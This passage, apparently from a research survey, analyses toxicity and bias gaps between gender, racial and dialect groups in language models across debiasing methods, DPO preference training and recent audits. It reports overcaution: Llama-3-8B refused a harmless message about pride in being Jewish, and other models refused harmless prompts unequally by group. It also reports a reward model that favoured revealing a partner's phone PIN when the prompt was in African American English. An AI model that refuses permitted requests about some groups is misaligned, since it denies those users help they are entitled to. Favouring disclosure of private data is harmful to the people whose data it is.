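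The unchanged model produced toxic text after 250 of the 350 prompts, and the model with UDDIA did so after 35. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, UDDIA's toxicity probability was 6.5 percent, about half that of DExperts.

Human raters confirmed part of this result. Three annotators rated 200 samples per model on a scale from 1 (least toxic) to 5, and the average scores were 1.66 for GPT-2, 1.25 for DExperts and 1.20 for UDDIA with only its toxicity loss. The annotators did not rate UDDIA with both losses.

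Adding the losses also seems to lower toxicity well. The gender loss alone divided the odds of toxic text by 3.7, and the toxicity loss alone divided them by 6.3. If these effects multiplied, using both losses would give a toxicity probability of 9.5 percent, close to the measured 10.0 percent.

Whether UDDIA treats the genders more equally is much less clear. Only 35 prompts led to toxic text, so at most 35 pairs (20.0 percent) could have had different results. That is below the unchanged model's 20.6 percent, so UDDIA would have had a smaller toxicity difference no matter how unequal its output was. If the 35 toxic results had been scattered at random over the 350 prompts, about 32 pairs would have differed, compared with the 27 that did. The remaining difference could be mostly chance or could reflect a real effect of gender.

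The change could also be due to sampling error. If the results are independent, the drop from 36 to 27 pairs is about 5 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so the 95 percent interval runs from a decrease of 13 points to an increase of 3. UDDIA's advantage over DExperts, 27 pairs against 35, is no more certain. Its advantage over the version with only a toxicity loss is a little more than two standard errors, but the two versions also differ greatly in average toxicity.

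These figures do not show which gender fared worse in each pair, so we cannot tell whether the gap between women and men became smaller or larger. With UDDIA, the gap between their averages could be as small as 0.6 points, if the 27 pairs were split 14 to 13, or as large as 15.4 points, if the same gender fared worse in all of them. For the unchanged model, it could be anything from zero to 20.6 points.

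The methods that aimed only at debiasing had larger toxicity differences than the unchanged model. The increase was about three standard errors for A-INLP (26 pairs), about two for SelfDe and for UDDIA with only the gender loss, and less than one for Trigger. Some increase is expected as toxicity falls from 71 percent towards 50, because more pairs can then differ by chance. This effect is too small to explain all of the increase for A-INLP, whose perplexity also rose from 25 to 87. Yang and colleagues suspect that the projection, which they took from earlier work, did not suit these prompts.

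Trigger did not reduce the difference in toxicity, even though it did well on another measure of bias. It reduced the difference in regard from 0.81 to 0.25 percent, almost as far as UDDIA with both losses, which reached 0.24 percent.

### The dialect test

To compare racial groups, Yang and colleagues used the 2,019 pairs of tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard English. The absolute gap and the odds ratio in the table are calculated from the toxicity probability for each dialect.

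| Method | Standard English | AAE | Absolute gap | Odds ratio | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 73.5% | 83.9% | 10.4 points | 1.88 | 23.3% |
| DAPT | 40.8% | 48.9% | 8.1 points | 1.39 | 32.2% |
| DExperts | 18.2% | 29.8% | 11.6 points | 1.91 | 28.2% |
| UDDIA, toxicity loss only | 21.1% | 33.1% | 12.0 points | 1.85 | 31.8% |
| UDDIA, both losses | 10.2% | 23.9% | 13.7 points | 2.76 | 23.0% |

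UDDIA with both losses had the lowest toxicity probability of any method for each dialect, including AAE. Yang and colleagues also say that it narrowed the toxicity gap between groups. For dialect, this can only refer to the pairwise difference, which fell by 0.3 points (about six of 2,019 pairs), well within the sampling error.

The gap between the averages widened from 10.4 to 13.7 points, a little over two standard errors. The odds ratio rose more clearly, by about three standard errors. UDDIA reduced the odds of toxic text by a factor of 24 for standard English and 17 for AAE. Among pairs in which only one version was toxic, it was the AAE version in 72 percent before the correction and 80 percent afterwards.

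Redo is one possible cause of the increase. Continuations of AAE prompts have higher perplexity, so more of them exceed the threshold, and each new attempt adjusts fewer layers. The longer generation times for AAE prompts suggest that this happened. But UDDIA with only the toxicity loss also uses redo, and its odds ratio was 1.85, about the same as for the unchanged model. The increase appeared only when Yang and colleagues added the race loss.

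The race loss also matches the test poorly. It compares tokens with words such as "African", "European" and "Asian" and with typical names, but the prompts differ in dialect and need not mention race. There is no obvious reason why correcting for tokens that signal race would equalise the model's response to a speaker's grammar and spelling.

DAPT has no term for race, yet it was the only method in the table to reduce the absolute gap, and it had the lowest odds ratio. But it also had the highest pairwise difference, so ranking by that measure would put it last. This is a reason not to rank the methods in the gender test by pairwise difference alone.

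The absolute gap would probably look different if it were measured across individual continuations. If the 25 continuations of a prompt were independent and all prompts in a dialect were equally risky, UDDIA's toxicity probabilities would mean that about 0.4 percent of continuations were toxic for standard English and 1.1 percent for AAE, compared with about 5.2 and 7.1 percent for the unchanged model. By this estimate, the absolute gap narrowed from 1.9 to 0.7 points, although the ratio rose from 1.4 to 2.5. A false-positive rate 0.7 points higher for AAE would be enough to produce the remaining gap.

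### Template prompts and larger models

The dialect test does not measure how UDDIA changes what a model writes about racial groups. Yang and colleagues used prompts that named racial groups only to test debiasing without the toxicity loss. These tests used GPT2-base. The toxicity difference compares average Perspective scores, apparently on a 100-point scale, and the table shows averages of five runs. The real-world prompts are the adapted *BOLD* sentences, which name the group explicitly.

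| Prompts | Unchanged | Trigger | SelfDe | A-INLP | UDDIA, debiasing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, templates | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gender, real-world | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| Race, templates | 13.67 | 4.31 | 8.96 | 1.83 | 2.70 |
| Race, real-world | 9.90 | 2.85 | 4.86 | 2.29 | 6.52 |

UDDIA reduced the race difference by 80 percent on templates but by only 34 percent on real-world prompts. For gender, it reduced the difference on templates but nearly tripled it on real-world prompts, from 0.42 to 1.16. The standard deviations between runs were about 0.2, so randomness in the continuations is unlikely to explain this increase. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to their simple classifier, which they chose for speed, and expect a better one to help.

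A-INLP had the smallest toxicity difference in three of these four tests but the largest in the test with 175 gender-swapped pairs. The two kinds of test differ in the model, the prompts and the measure, so the published results do not show why. They do show that a method's success on templates is a poor predictor of its performance on prompts that often lead to toxic text.

UDDIA's debiasing was also less effective in larger versions of GPT-2, where it lowered the combined bias scores on gender templates by a smaller amount. Yang and colleagues left open whether it would work on a model as large as GPT-3. Esiobu and colleagues found that self-debiasing worked best with GPT2-XL. They did not test triggers, another method, on a 175-billion-parameter model because searching for them can require too much computing power.

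Yang and colleagues say that gaps between groups remained after UDDIA. They also say that they corrected for gender and racial bias separately, although real applications would need to correct for both at once.

### Later tests

*LIDAO* tests UDDIA on other models. It uses the same 175 pairs with GPT-2 Large, a 7-billion-parameter version of OPT, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, which was trained further to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues generated 10 continuations per prompt with GPT-2 Large and 5 with the others. They left out redo, which they found slow and of little benefit in their setting, and excluded texts with a perplexity above 200.

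They compared UDDIA with their own method, LIDAO, which uses the same estimates of gender and toxicity but lets a token reveal either gender or toxicity, but not both. An extended version, eLIDAO, also makes the model more likely to mention the gender given in the prompt. The table shows the difference between the genders in maximum Perspective score, multiplied by 100. The researchers determined each text's gender from the gender words in either the continuation alone or the prompt and continuation together.

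| Model | Gender words from | Unchanged | UDDIA | LIDAO | eLIDAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | continuation | 9.35 | 11.74 | 9.88 | 5.91 |
| GPT-2 Large | prompt and continuation | 16.84 | 11.74 | 8.28 | 5.91 |
| OPT | continuation | 0.78 | 1.69 | 0.00 | 9.10 |
| OPT | prompt and continuation | 0.78 | 2.94 | 6.29 | 4.80 |
| Falcon | continuation | 12.64 | 14.94 | 10.16 | 3.95 |
| Falcon | prompt and continuation | 0.79 | 3.97 | 1.30 | 1.03 |

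UDDIA lowered average toxicity in all three models but increased the difference in five of the six comparisons. For example, with gender words from the prompt and continuation, Falcon's average toxicity score fell from 0.14 to 0.11, but the gender difference rose from 0.79 to 3.97.

However, the difference is a very unstable measure, because changing one text could change it considerably. It appears to depend on the single most toxic text for each gender, which would explain why several figures are identical for the two ways of determining gender. These results therefore do not establish that UDDIA makes newer models less equal, but they also do not support the idea that the improvement in the original gender test carries over to those models.

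LIDAO had a smaller difference than UDDIA in five of the six comparisons, and eLIDAO did in four. Both have the same problem with the measure, and neither reduced the difference consistently. Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the fluency and friendliness of detoxified texts from Falcon. The raters preferred LIDAO in 30.0 percent of cases and UDDIA in 27.1 percent, and judged the rest to be ties. The study did not test race because no ready-made set of suitable prompts existed.

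More recent methods for debiasing during generation tend not to change a model's internal layers. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to change hidden layers led to "generative collapse", and instead adjusts the final logits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. UDDIA changes only the bias terms in the layers, but it could still cause this collapse in newer models. It also requires access to the weights, which many commercial models' providers do not give. *BiasFilter* (2025) avoids this requirement by scoring short segments of text as the model generates them and continuing from selected candidates. It reports lower bias in both open models and models available only through an API.

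## Gaps that remain after preference training

Developers of chat models rely mainly on preference training, which changes a model's weights before release, whereas methods such as UDDIA correct the model as it generates text. Preference training can bring measured toxicity close to zero, but how much it helps a group depends on how often the group appears in the preference data, what the preferred answers contain, and how the model wrote about the group beforehand. In a study of Pythia and Llama models, the gap between negative text about gender-diverse people and negative text about women and men widened in three of four models after the full training sequence. There is less evidence on gaps between racial groups.

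### The DPO loss and its implicit reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model is trained to score answers in line with their choices, and the language model is trained to write answers that score highly. A penalty limits how far it moves from a reference model, usually a copy of the model at the start of this stage. For example, for the family of open models described in Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe answers and chose the safest of several answers, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on these choices.

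Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. For each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises the loss

−ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − β ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)))

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, π₀ is the reference model's probability, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

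An answer's implicit reward is β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), which is positive if training made the answer more likely and negative if training made it less likely. The full reward has another term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. This term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, but not when comparing answers to different prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues also give a formula for the model that would fit a set of rewards r perfectly. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. If the reward for toxic answers is lower by d than for non-toxic answers, training divides the odds of a toxic answer by e^(d/β).

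With β = 0.1 and d = 0.3, training divides the odds of toxic text by about 20. Suppose a model originally writes toxic text in 20 percent of answers about women and 10 percent of answers about men. After training, the rates are 1.2 and 0.6 percent. The absolute gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to less than 1, but the odds ratio stays at 2.25 because training divides the odds for both groups by the same number.

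Preference training can also create a gap where none existed. If both groups start at 10 percent but d is half as large for one of them, the rates after training are 0.6 and 2.4 percent. This could happen if the preference data has few examples about that group, so the model learns less about which texts about it are toxic.

At β = 0.1, the reference model does not strongly limit how far training can shift the odds of a toxic answer. Under DPO's model of human choice, d = 0.3 means that people prefer the non-toxic answer only 57 percent of the time, yet even this weak preference is enough to divide those odds by 20. In practice, training may stop well short of a 20-fold reduction, which would leave more of the original gap.

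### What preference data contains about a group

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Helpful and Harmless (HH), an Anthropic preference dataset that developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two answers. The researchers read about 4,200 of the preferred conversations. They judged only 11.8 percent acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and included hostile opinions about minorities that the crowdworkers had preferred because the alternative was worse.

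Identity words are also unevenly distributed in HH. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harmless part, where people tried to provoke the model, while "American" and "young" are more frequent in the helpful part, which has many conversations about topics like cooking. Some groups are therefore mentioned mainly in hostile conversations. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on HH with DPO, the models' needless refusals differed between groups.

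Preference datasets hardly mention some groups. Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, searched three of these datasets for words such as "transgender", "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". They found 1,043 examples in SHP (which comes from Reddit), 250 in HH and 12 in OASST1. By the audit's figures, HH has about 155,000 pairs of answers, so roughly one in 600 contains such a word. The search terms did not include "genderfluid", the identity with the highest toxicity figure in the same study.

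The few examples about transgender and nonbinary people often involve conflict. SHP includes arguments over transgender athletes. In one HH conversation, a user keeps asking for insults for transgender people until the assistant lists slurs. OASST1 has a request for help finding transgender healthcare and a story prompt about a nonbinary dolphin.

A hostile preferred answer does more damage in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate good answers, than in direct preference optimization (DPO). If developers use the preferred answers alone for SFT, the model learns to reproduce the hostile ones too, without the contrast with a worse answer that DPO provides. Ovalle and colleagues suspect that DPO then amplifies what the model learned in SFT, although they did not train models on cleaned data to test this.

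### Negative text about gender-diverse people

Ovalle and colleagues compared four base models (Pythia with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 and 13 billion) with three tuned versions of each, trained with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They tuned the models on the three datasets in the search, with β set to 0.1. None of these datasets was specifically meant to reduce gender bias.

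The prompts came from TANGO, a test set about people disclosing their gender, such as "Alex is genderfluid". The researchers combined 100 names, 50 identities and 18 ways of disclosing an identity into 90,000 prompts. Four identities were "woman", "girl", "man" and "boy", and the other 46 were gender-diverse, such as "transgender", "agender" and "two-spirit". Each model wrote up to 200 tokens per prompt, and a classifier labelled the regard of the text as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers excluded texts that mostly repeated the prompt.

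The gap in the table is the share of negative texts for the 46 gender-diverse identities minus the share for the other four, in percentage points.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

With DPO alone, the gap shrank in both Pythia models and more than doubled in Llama 13B. Ovalle and colleagues report a significant reduction in three of the four models, but the change in Llama 7B, from 7.02 to 6.84, is far too small to distinguish from chance. SFT followed by DPO widened the gap in every model except Pythia 2.8B.

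SFT accounts for most of the increase in Llama 13B's gap, which fits the suspicion that imitating preferred answers causes harm. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO without SFT also widened the gap by more than 5 points. The 95 percent intervals extend about 1 point on either side of each figure, but they probably reflect only variation between the sampled texts. The comparison group had just four identities, so different identity words could have changed the gaps by more than that.

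Regard and toxicity can also diverge. Given the prompt "Gentle is living as an out and proud bigender person and", the base version of Llama 13B generated text describing transitioning as a slow but important process. The DPO version generated text saying that the person was living a lie, "afraid that if her bosses find out they will fire her". The classifier's probability of negative regard was 5 percent for the first text and over 90 percent for the second, although the second describes discrimination and contains no insult.

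Ovalle and colleagues examined 100 texts that had become much more negative after DPO. Stories of hardship made up between 13 and 25 percent of them, depending on the model. The researchers selected these texts for their large change, so the percentages do not show how common such stories are in the models' output overall.

### Testing the implicit reward

DPO's loss makes it possible to check whether training favoured a hostile statement about one group over the same statement about another. Ovalle and colleagues took sentences such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" from WinoQueer, a collection of stigmatising statements based on the experiences of LGBTQ+ people. They paired each sentence with a version about cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, and presented both as answers to the same question. For each of 15,600 pairs, they calculated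 which version had the higher implicit reward. If training favoured neither version, the one about gender-diverse people should have the higher reward about half the time.

The right-hand column of the next table shows how much the regard gap changed during the same DPO stage, calculated from the previous table's unrounded figures.

| Model | Reference model | Gender-diverse version has higher reward | Change in regard gap, in points |
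|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | base | 57.7% | −3.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | SFT | 50.7% | +0.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | base | 71.6% | −3.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | SFT | 61.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama 7B | base | 83.5% | −0.2 |
| Llama 7B | SFT | 77.7% | +3.4 |
| Llama 13B | base | 74.4% | +5.6 |
| Llama 13B | SFT | 91.5% | +0.8 |

In seven of the eight cases, the rate is clearly above 50 percent. But the reward only measures how much training changes a sentence's probability. For example, the reference model might give the transgender version of a sentence a probability of 2 in a million and the cisgender version 4 in a million, and training might raise the first to 3 in a million and leave the second unchanged. The transgender version would then have the higher reward, even though the trained model still gives it a lower probability.

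Training might also have made "transgender" more likely relative to "cisgender" in any sentence, hostile or not. Repeating the calculation with harmless sentences would show how much of the result comes from this general shift.

The rewards poorly predict what the models write. The rate was highest for Llama 13B after SFT, where DPO hardly changed the regard gap. For Pythia 6.9B without SFT, training favoured the gender-diverse version in 72 percent of pairs, and the regard gap shrank.

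Ovalle and colleagues also tested whether training favoured the gender-diverse version more often when the reference model already favoured it. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.21 for Llama and between −0.37 and −0.01 for Pythia. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation, so the reference model's bias on individual sentences explains little of what DPO favoured.

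### Toxic text before and after preference training

An earlier study, *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023), measured toxicity in small versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT without preference training. Each model wrote 100 tokens after each of 19,800 prompts, such as "Sam is nonbinary and", and Perspective API scored only the added text. Across the three models, 0.5 percent of the texts about men were toxic, compared with 4 percent about women and 16 percent about genderfluid people.

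A manual check partly supported the toxicity scores. Transgender members of the research team reviewed 20 texts about transgender people that Perspective API had flagged, and judged 19 of them toxic. The team did not repeat this check for texts about genderfluid or genderqueer people, so the classifier could still have scored those texts as more toxic because they contained those words. OPT's output was also repetitive, which may have raised its scores.

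The 2024 study also reports Perspective API toxicity figures for its tuned models. It labels them as the percentage of toxic text, but the seven figures add up to 99.3 percent. Separate rates would be unlikely to total so close to 100 percent, so the figures are probably each identity's share of all the toxic texts. The study does not report how many texts the figures are based on. To put the two studies on the same scale, the last column of the table converts the 2023 rates into shares, assuming equal numbers of texts for each identity.

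| Identity | 2024, tuned models (probably shares) | 2023, untuned models (rates) | 2023, converted to shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Woman | 3.2% | 4% | 8.6% |
| Transgender | 7.2% | 3% | 6.5% |
| Nonbinary | 8.1% | 3% | 6.5% |
| Gender-nonconforming | 18.3% | 9% | 19.4% |
| Genderqueer | 20.1% | 11% | 23.7% |
| Genderfluid | 42.3% | 16% | 34.4% |

The two studies don't show that preference training raised the toxicity rate for genderfluid people from 16 to 42 percent, or lowered the rate for men from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. Even the shares are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different models, prompts and text lengths, and the 2024 study may have grouped a different number of identities under each label. For example, its prompts include six identities that contain "genderqueer" but only two that contain "genderfluid".

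The two studies can be compared by how they rank the groups. Men have the lowest figure in both, and genderfluid, genderqueer and gender-nonconforming people have the three highest, in the same order. The pattern in untuned models thus also appears in tuned ones, but the rankings do not show whether tuning made it stronger or weaker.

The 2024 shares are a little more informative for women and men. If each label covers two words ("woman" and "girl", "man" and "boy"), both groups had the same number of prompts, so the ratio of their shares is close to the ratio of their toxicity rates. On that assumption, the tuned models wrote about 30 times as much toxic text about women as about men. Because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from 21 to 65, and the number of toxic texts about men may have been very small.

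In the 2023 study, disclosure phrases like "came out as" mostly led to lower toxicity scores than a plain "is", but in the 2024 study they led to more negative regard. Both results could occur if a model responded to "came out as" with more stories of rejection but fewer insults.

### Race in the Llama 2 results

No equivalent study for race follows the same models through SFT and DPO with matched prompts. *Llama 2* breaks down toxicity by group before and after tuning. Its test used ToxiGen prompts about 13 minorities, one continuation per prompt at a low temperature, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations for the racial and ethnic groups and for women. Llama 2-Chat, the tuned version of Llama 2, went through SFT and RLHF. The other two pairs are base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so they do not isolate the effect of preference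 training.

| Group | Llama 2 70B, before and after | Falcon 7B, before and after | MPT 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 32.9, 0 | 18.3, 9.2 | 33.6, 28.8 |
| Women | 31.1, 0.16 | 17.3, 9.1 | 24.3, 13.0 |
| Latino | 30.4, 0 | 18.0, 8.6 | 28.4, 25.3 |
| Black | 28.4, 0 | 16.8, 7.8 | 25.0, 17.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 21.4, 0 | 13.0, 6.7 | 23.2, 14.6 |
| Asian | 21.3, 0 | 9.1, 6.2 | 15.4, 15.9 |
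| Native American | 20.1, 0 | 15.3, 8.6 | 19.5, 13.9 |
| Chinese | 16.9, 0 | 10.1, 8.0 | 16.3, 15.3 |

Tuning eliminated nearly all measured toxicity in Llama 2, along with differences of up to 16 percentage points between these groups. The figures for women are consistent with a set of 641 prompts, in which a single toxic text would be 0.16 percent. The figures for Black people are consistent with 591 prompts. A true rate of up to 0.5 percent could still produce no toxic texts in 591 attempts, so the zeros cannot show that the groups are equal at these low rates. The toxicity figures also leave out refusals, which *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) examines for the same groups.

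Tuning affected groups unequally in MPT, whose toxicity rates stayed high enough to compare. It nearly halved toxicity for women but left it unchanged for Asian people, a difference of more than four standard errors. Falcon's rates fell for every group and became more similar.

These results are of little use for measuring the gap between Black and white people or between women and men, because ToxiGen has no prompts about white people or men. ToxiGen also uses different prompts for each minority, and some may be more hostile than others. Comparing results before and after tuning avoids part of this problem, since the prompts stay the same.

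*Llama 2* includes white people and men in a separate test with BOLD prompts, but that test measures sentiment, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For the 70B model, tuning raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.43 for African Americans and from 0.28 to 0.40 for European Americans. The average rose from 0.44 to 0.49 for actresses and from 0.28 to 0.44 for actors. Both gaps narrowed, but African Americans and actresses, whom one might expect a biased model to treat worse, had the higher scores before and after tuning.

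Similar tables for newer open models are hard to find. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a test with ToxiGen prompts and the same kind of classifier, but comparing groups before and after preference training would require each group's rate at both stages. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that instruction-tuned models such as Mistral 7B Instruct were less toxic than their base versions, but this result is about average toxicity rather than gaps between groups. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers all 13 ToxiGen groups and newer models such as DeepSeek-R1-32B, but its main comparison between groups is of refusals.

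### Dialect bias in reward models

The best recent evidence related to race is about the reward used in preference training, with dialect as a stand-in for race. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models, including some DPO models scored by their implicit reward. It took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a set of rules to translate both prompts and answers into African American English (AAE).

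All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. In standard English, a DPO model gave a refusal a higher reward than an answer that revealed the PIN, but in AAE it did the reverse.

If a reward model is worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones in AAE, the reward difference d is likely to be smaller for that dialect, so preference training should reduce toxicity less after AAE prompts. Mire and colleagues did not measure toxic output after training, so this is still a prediction.

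They also compared the rewards for the same text in both dialects. With the rule-based translations, every model gave higher rewards to standard English. With 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, most of them the tweets from Groenwold and colleagues, six models gave higher rewards to standard English, nine gave higher rewards to AAE and two showed no significant difference. The artificial wording of the rule-based translations may therefore have lowered the rewards more than the dialect itself did, and could also explain some of the 4-point drop in accuracy.

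## Group differences in chat models that rarely produce toxic text

After preference training, some chat models produce almost no toxic text in tests. The absolute gap between groups is then tiny, but a few answers can make the ratio several times larger, and a score may depend more on how a model words its refusals than on any hostility. These models can still treat groups differently in ways that matter but aren't toxicity gaps, such as which harmless requests they refuse or whom they pick for a job.

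### When the score measures the refusal

*TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with 30 prompts that asked for harmful text, such as a message telling someone they are worthless. The prompts covered personal insults, body shaming, threats, hate speech against minorities, age discrimination and online bullying. All four models refused every prompt but still received toxicity scores of 0.050 (Claude Haiku), 0.060 (Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and 0.085 (Mistral 7B) on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely toxic).

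These scores come largely from the scoring rule. A program searches each reply for ten words and phrases, including "I can't", "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "harmful", and gives any reply that contains one a score of 0.05. It sends the remaining replies to a judge, Claude Haiku, which is also one of the four tested models. A refusal that contains "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" therefore scores exactly 0.05 however long it is, so Mistral's higher score must come from replies that contained none of the ten phrases. Srikantha and colleagues instead attribute it to Mistral's long, apologetic refusals. One of Gemma's refusals, which began "That's not something I'm able to do", also contained none of the phrases.

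The averages don't show what was in those replies. Mistral's average of 0.085 could come from 21 polite refusals that the judge scored at 0.1 or from three replies scored at 0.4, with all the others at 0.05 in either case. The rule can also miss toxic text, because an insult that includes "unable to" gets 0.05 without being scored by the judge.

TriEval does not report toxicity scores by group, but its scoring rule could easily produce a gap between groups. Suppose a model refuses every request to insult women with "I can't do that" and every request to insult men with "Let's keep this respectful". If the judge gives the second reply a 0, the model would score 0.05 for women and 0 for men. Although neither reply is toxic, that gap would be larger than the one between the best and worst models in the study.

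A separate part of TriEval compared answers to 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the gender, race, religion, age or nationality they named. The judge found no bias in any model. Llama 3 and Mistral described a male chief executive as confident and decisive and a female one as empathetic and collaborative, but the judge accepted this because both descriptions were positive. If each category had six pairs, a model that generally showed bias in 40 percent of gender pairs would have about a 5 percent chance of showing none in all six.

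### Harmful answers by group in a 2026 audit

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports results for each group from a much larger test. It covers more than 20 open-weight chat models, which anyone can download, and about 251,000 ToxiGen prompts on 13 minorities, half of them toxic and half harmless. Each model answered each prompt once, and a judge model sorted the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that led to an unsafe answer.

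This rate is similar to a toxic fraction but broader. An answer counts as unsafe if it contains, agrees with or helps to produce toxic, harmful or discriminatory content, so a politely worded defence of a stereotype would count. The table shows the rates, in percent, for women and for the racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Silma-9B | Jais-7B | Airavata-7B |
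|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.65 | 3.80 | 4.58 |
| Black | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 2.91 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Latino | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 3.20 | 2.20 | 4.81 |
| Mexican | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 2.11 | 2.21 | 3.56 |
| Asian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.83 | 1.62 | 2.58 |
| Chinese | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 2.96 | 3.61 | 2.96 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 2.28 | 2.65 | 2.93 |
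| Native American | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 3.06 | 1.95 | 5.66 |

Qwen and Gemma had toxicity rates near zero for every group. If about half of the prompts for each group were toxic, Qwen's rate of 0.02 percent for Chinese people is about two answers out of 9,500. Its rate for Black people was zero, so the ratio between the two rates is infinite, but it depends on those two answers.

Llama-3.1-8B's rate of toxic answers was more than three times as high for Chinese people as for Mexican people, but the difference was only 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 16 answers against 5. The choice of judge made a much larger difference. The main judge, Llama-3.3-70B, put the model's overall rate at 0.11 percent, while a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, put it at 1.12 percent. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. If they also disagreed more often about one group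 than another, the ranking of the groups could change.

A researcher checked the audit's judges by reading 50 answers on which the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These figures are inconsistent, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge on each answer. The check therefore doesn't establish which judge is better.

Silma, Jais and Airavata produced enough unsafe answers to compare groups meaningfully. Jais gave unsafe answers to 3.80 percent of the toxic prompts about women and 1.62 percent of those about Asian people. This difference, about nine standard errors, is too large to be due to chance, but it might be due to differences between the groups' prompts. Jais's rate for Chinese people was more than twice its rate for Asian people, even though the two groups overlap. As in the Llama 2 test, there are no prompts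 about men or white people for comparison.

The audit concludes that models protect people with disabilities less well than prominent racial and religious groups. The rates by group only weakly support this as a general claim. Airavata had a rate of 8.99 percent for mental disability, far above its rate for any other group, but no other model's highest rate was clearly for a disability group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate, 0.05 percent, for mental disability.

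A near-zero rate also depends on the prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to only 0.22 percent of the toxic ToxiGen prompts but to 29.71 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which mostly request other kinds of harmful help. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a toxicity probability of 2.58 percent after non-toxic sentence openings and 62.79 percent after toxic ones, as scored by Perspective API. The audit put what appears to be the same model at 0.11 percent. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests differ in prompts, scorer and measure. But a model that seems to produce no toxic text may only have been tested on prompts that trigger refusals. Matched prompts about different groups, written to resemble the toxic openings, could still reveal a gap in such a model.

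### The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap

A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing harmless prompts about a group too often, which is called over-protection. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that it might produce something discriminatory. Under-protection means that a model does too little to stop harmful answers about a group.

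Comparing overall refusal rates can be misleading, because a group with more toxic prompts in the test will usually have more refusals. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* therefore calculates an adjusted refusal rate for each group, which is the rate we would expect if the group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts as the whole test. The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap for group C is the actual rate minus the adjusted one:

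Δ = P(refusal | C) − [P(refusal | C, toxic) P(toxic) + P(refusal | C, harmless) P(harmless)]

The audit labels a positive gap over-protection and a negative gap under-protection. An example shows why these labels are wrong. Suppose half the prompts in a test are toxic, but the share is 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B. For both groups, a model refuses 80 percent of toxic prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones.

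| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual refusal rate | 52% | 38% |
| Adjusted refusal rate | 45% | 45% |
| Refusal gap | +7 points | −7 points |

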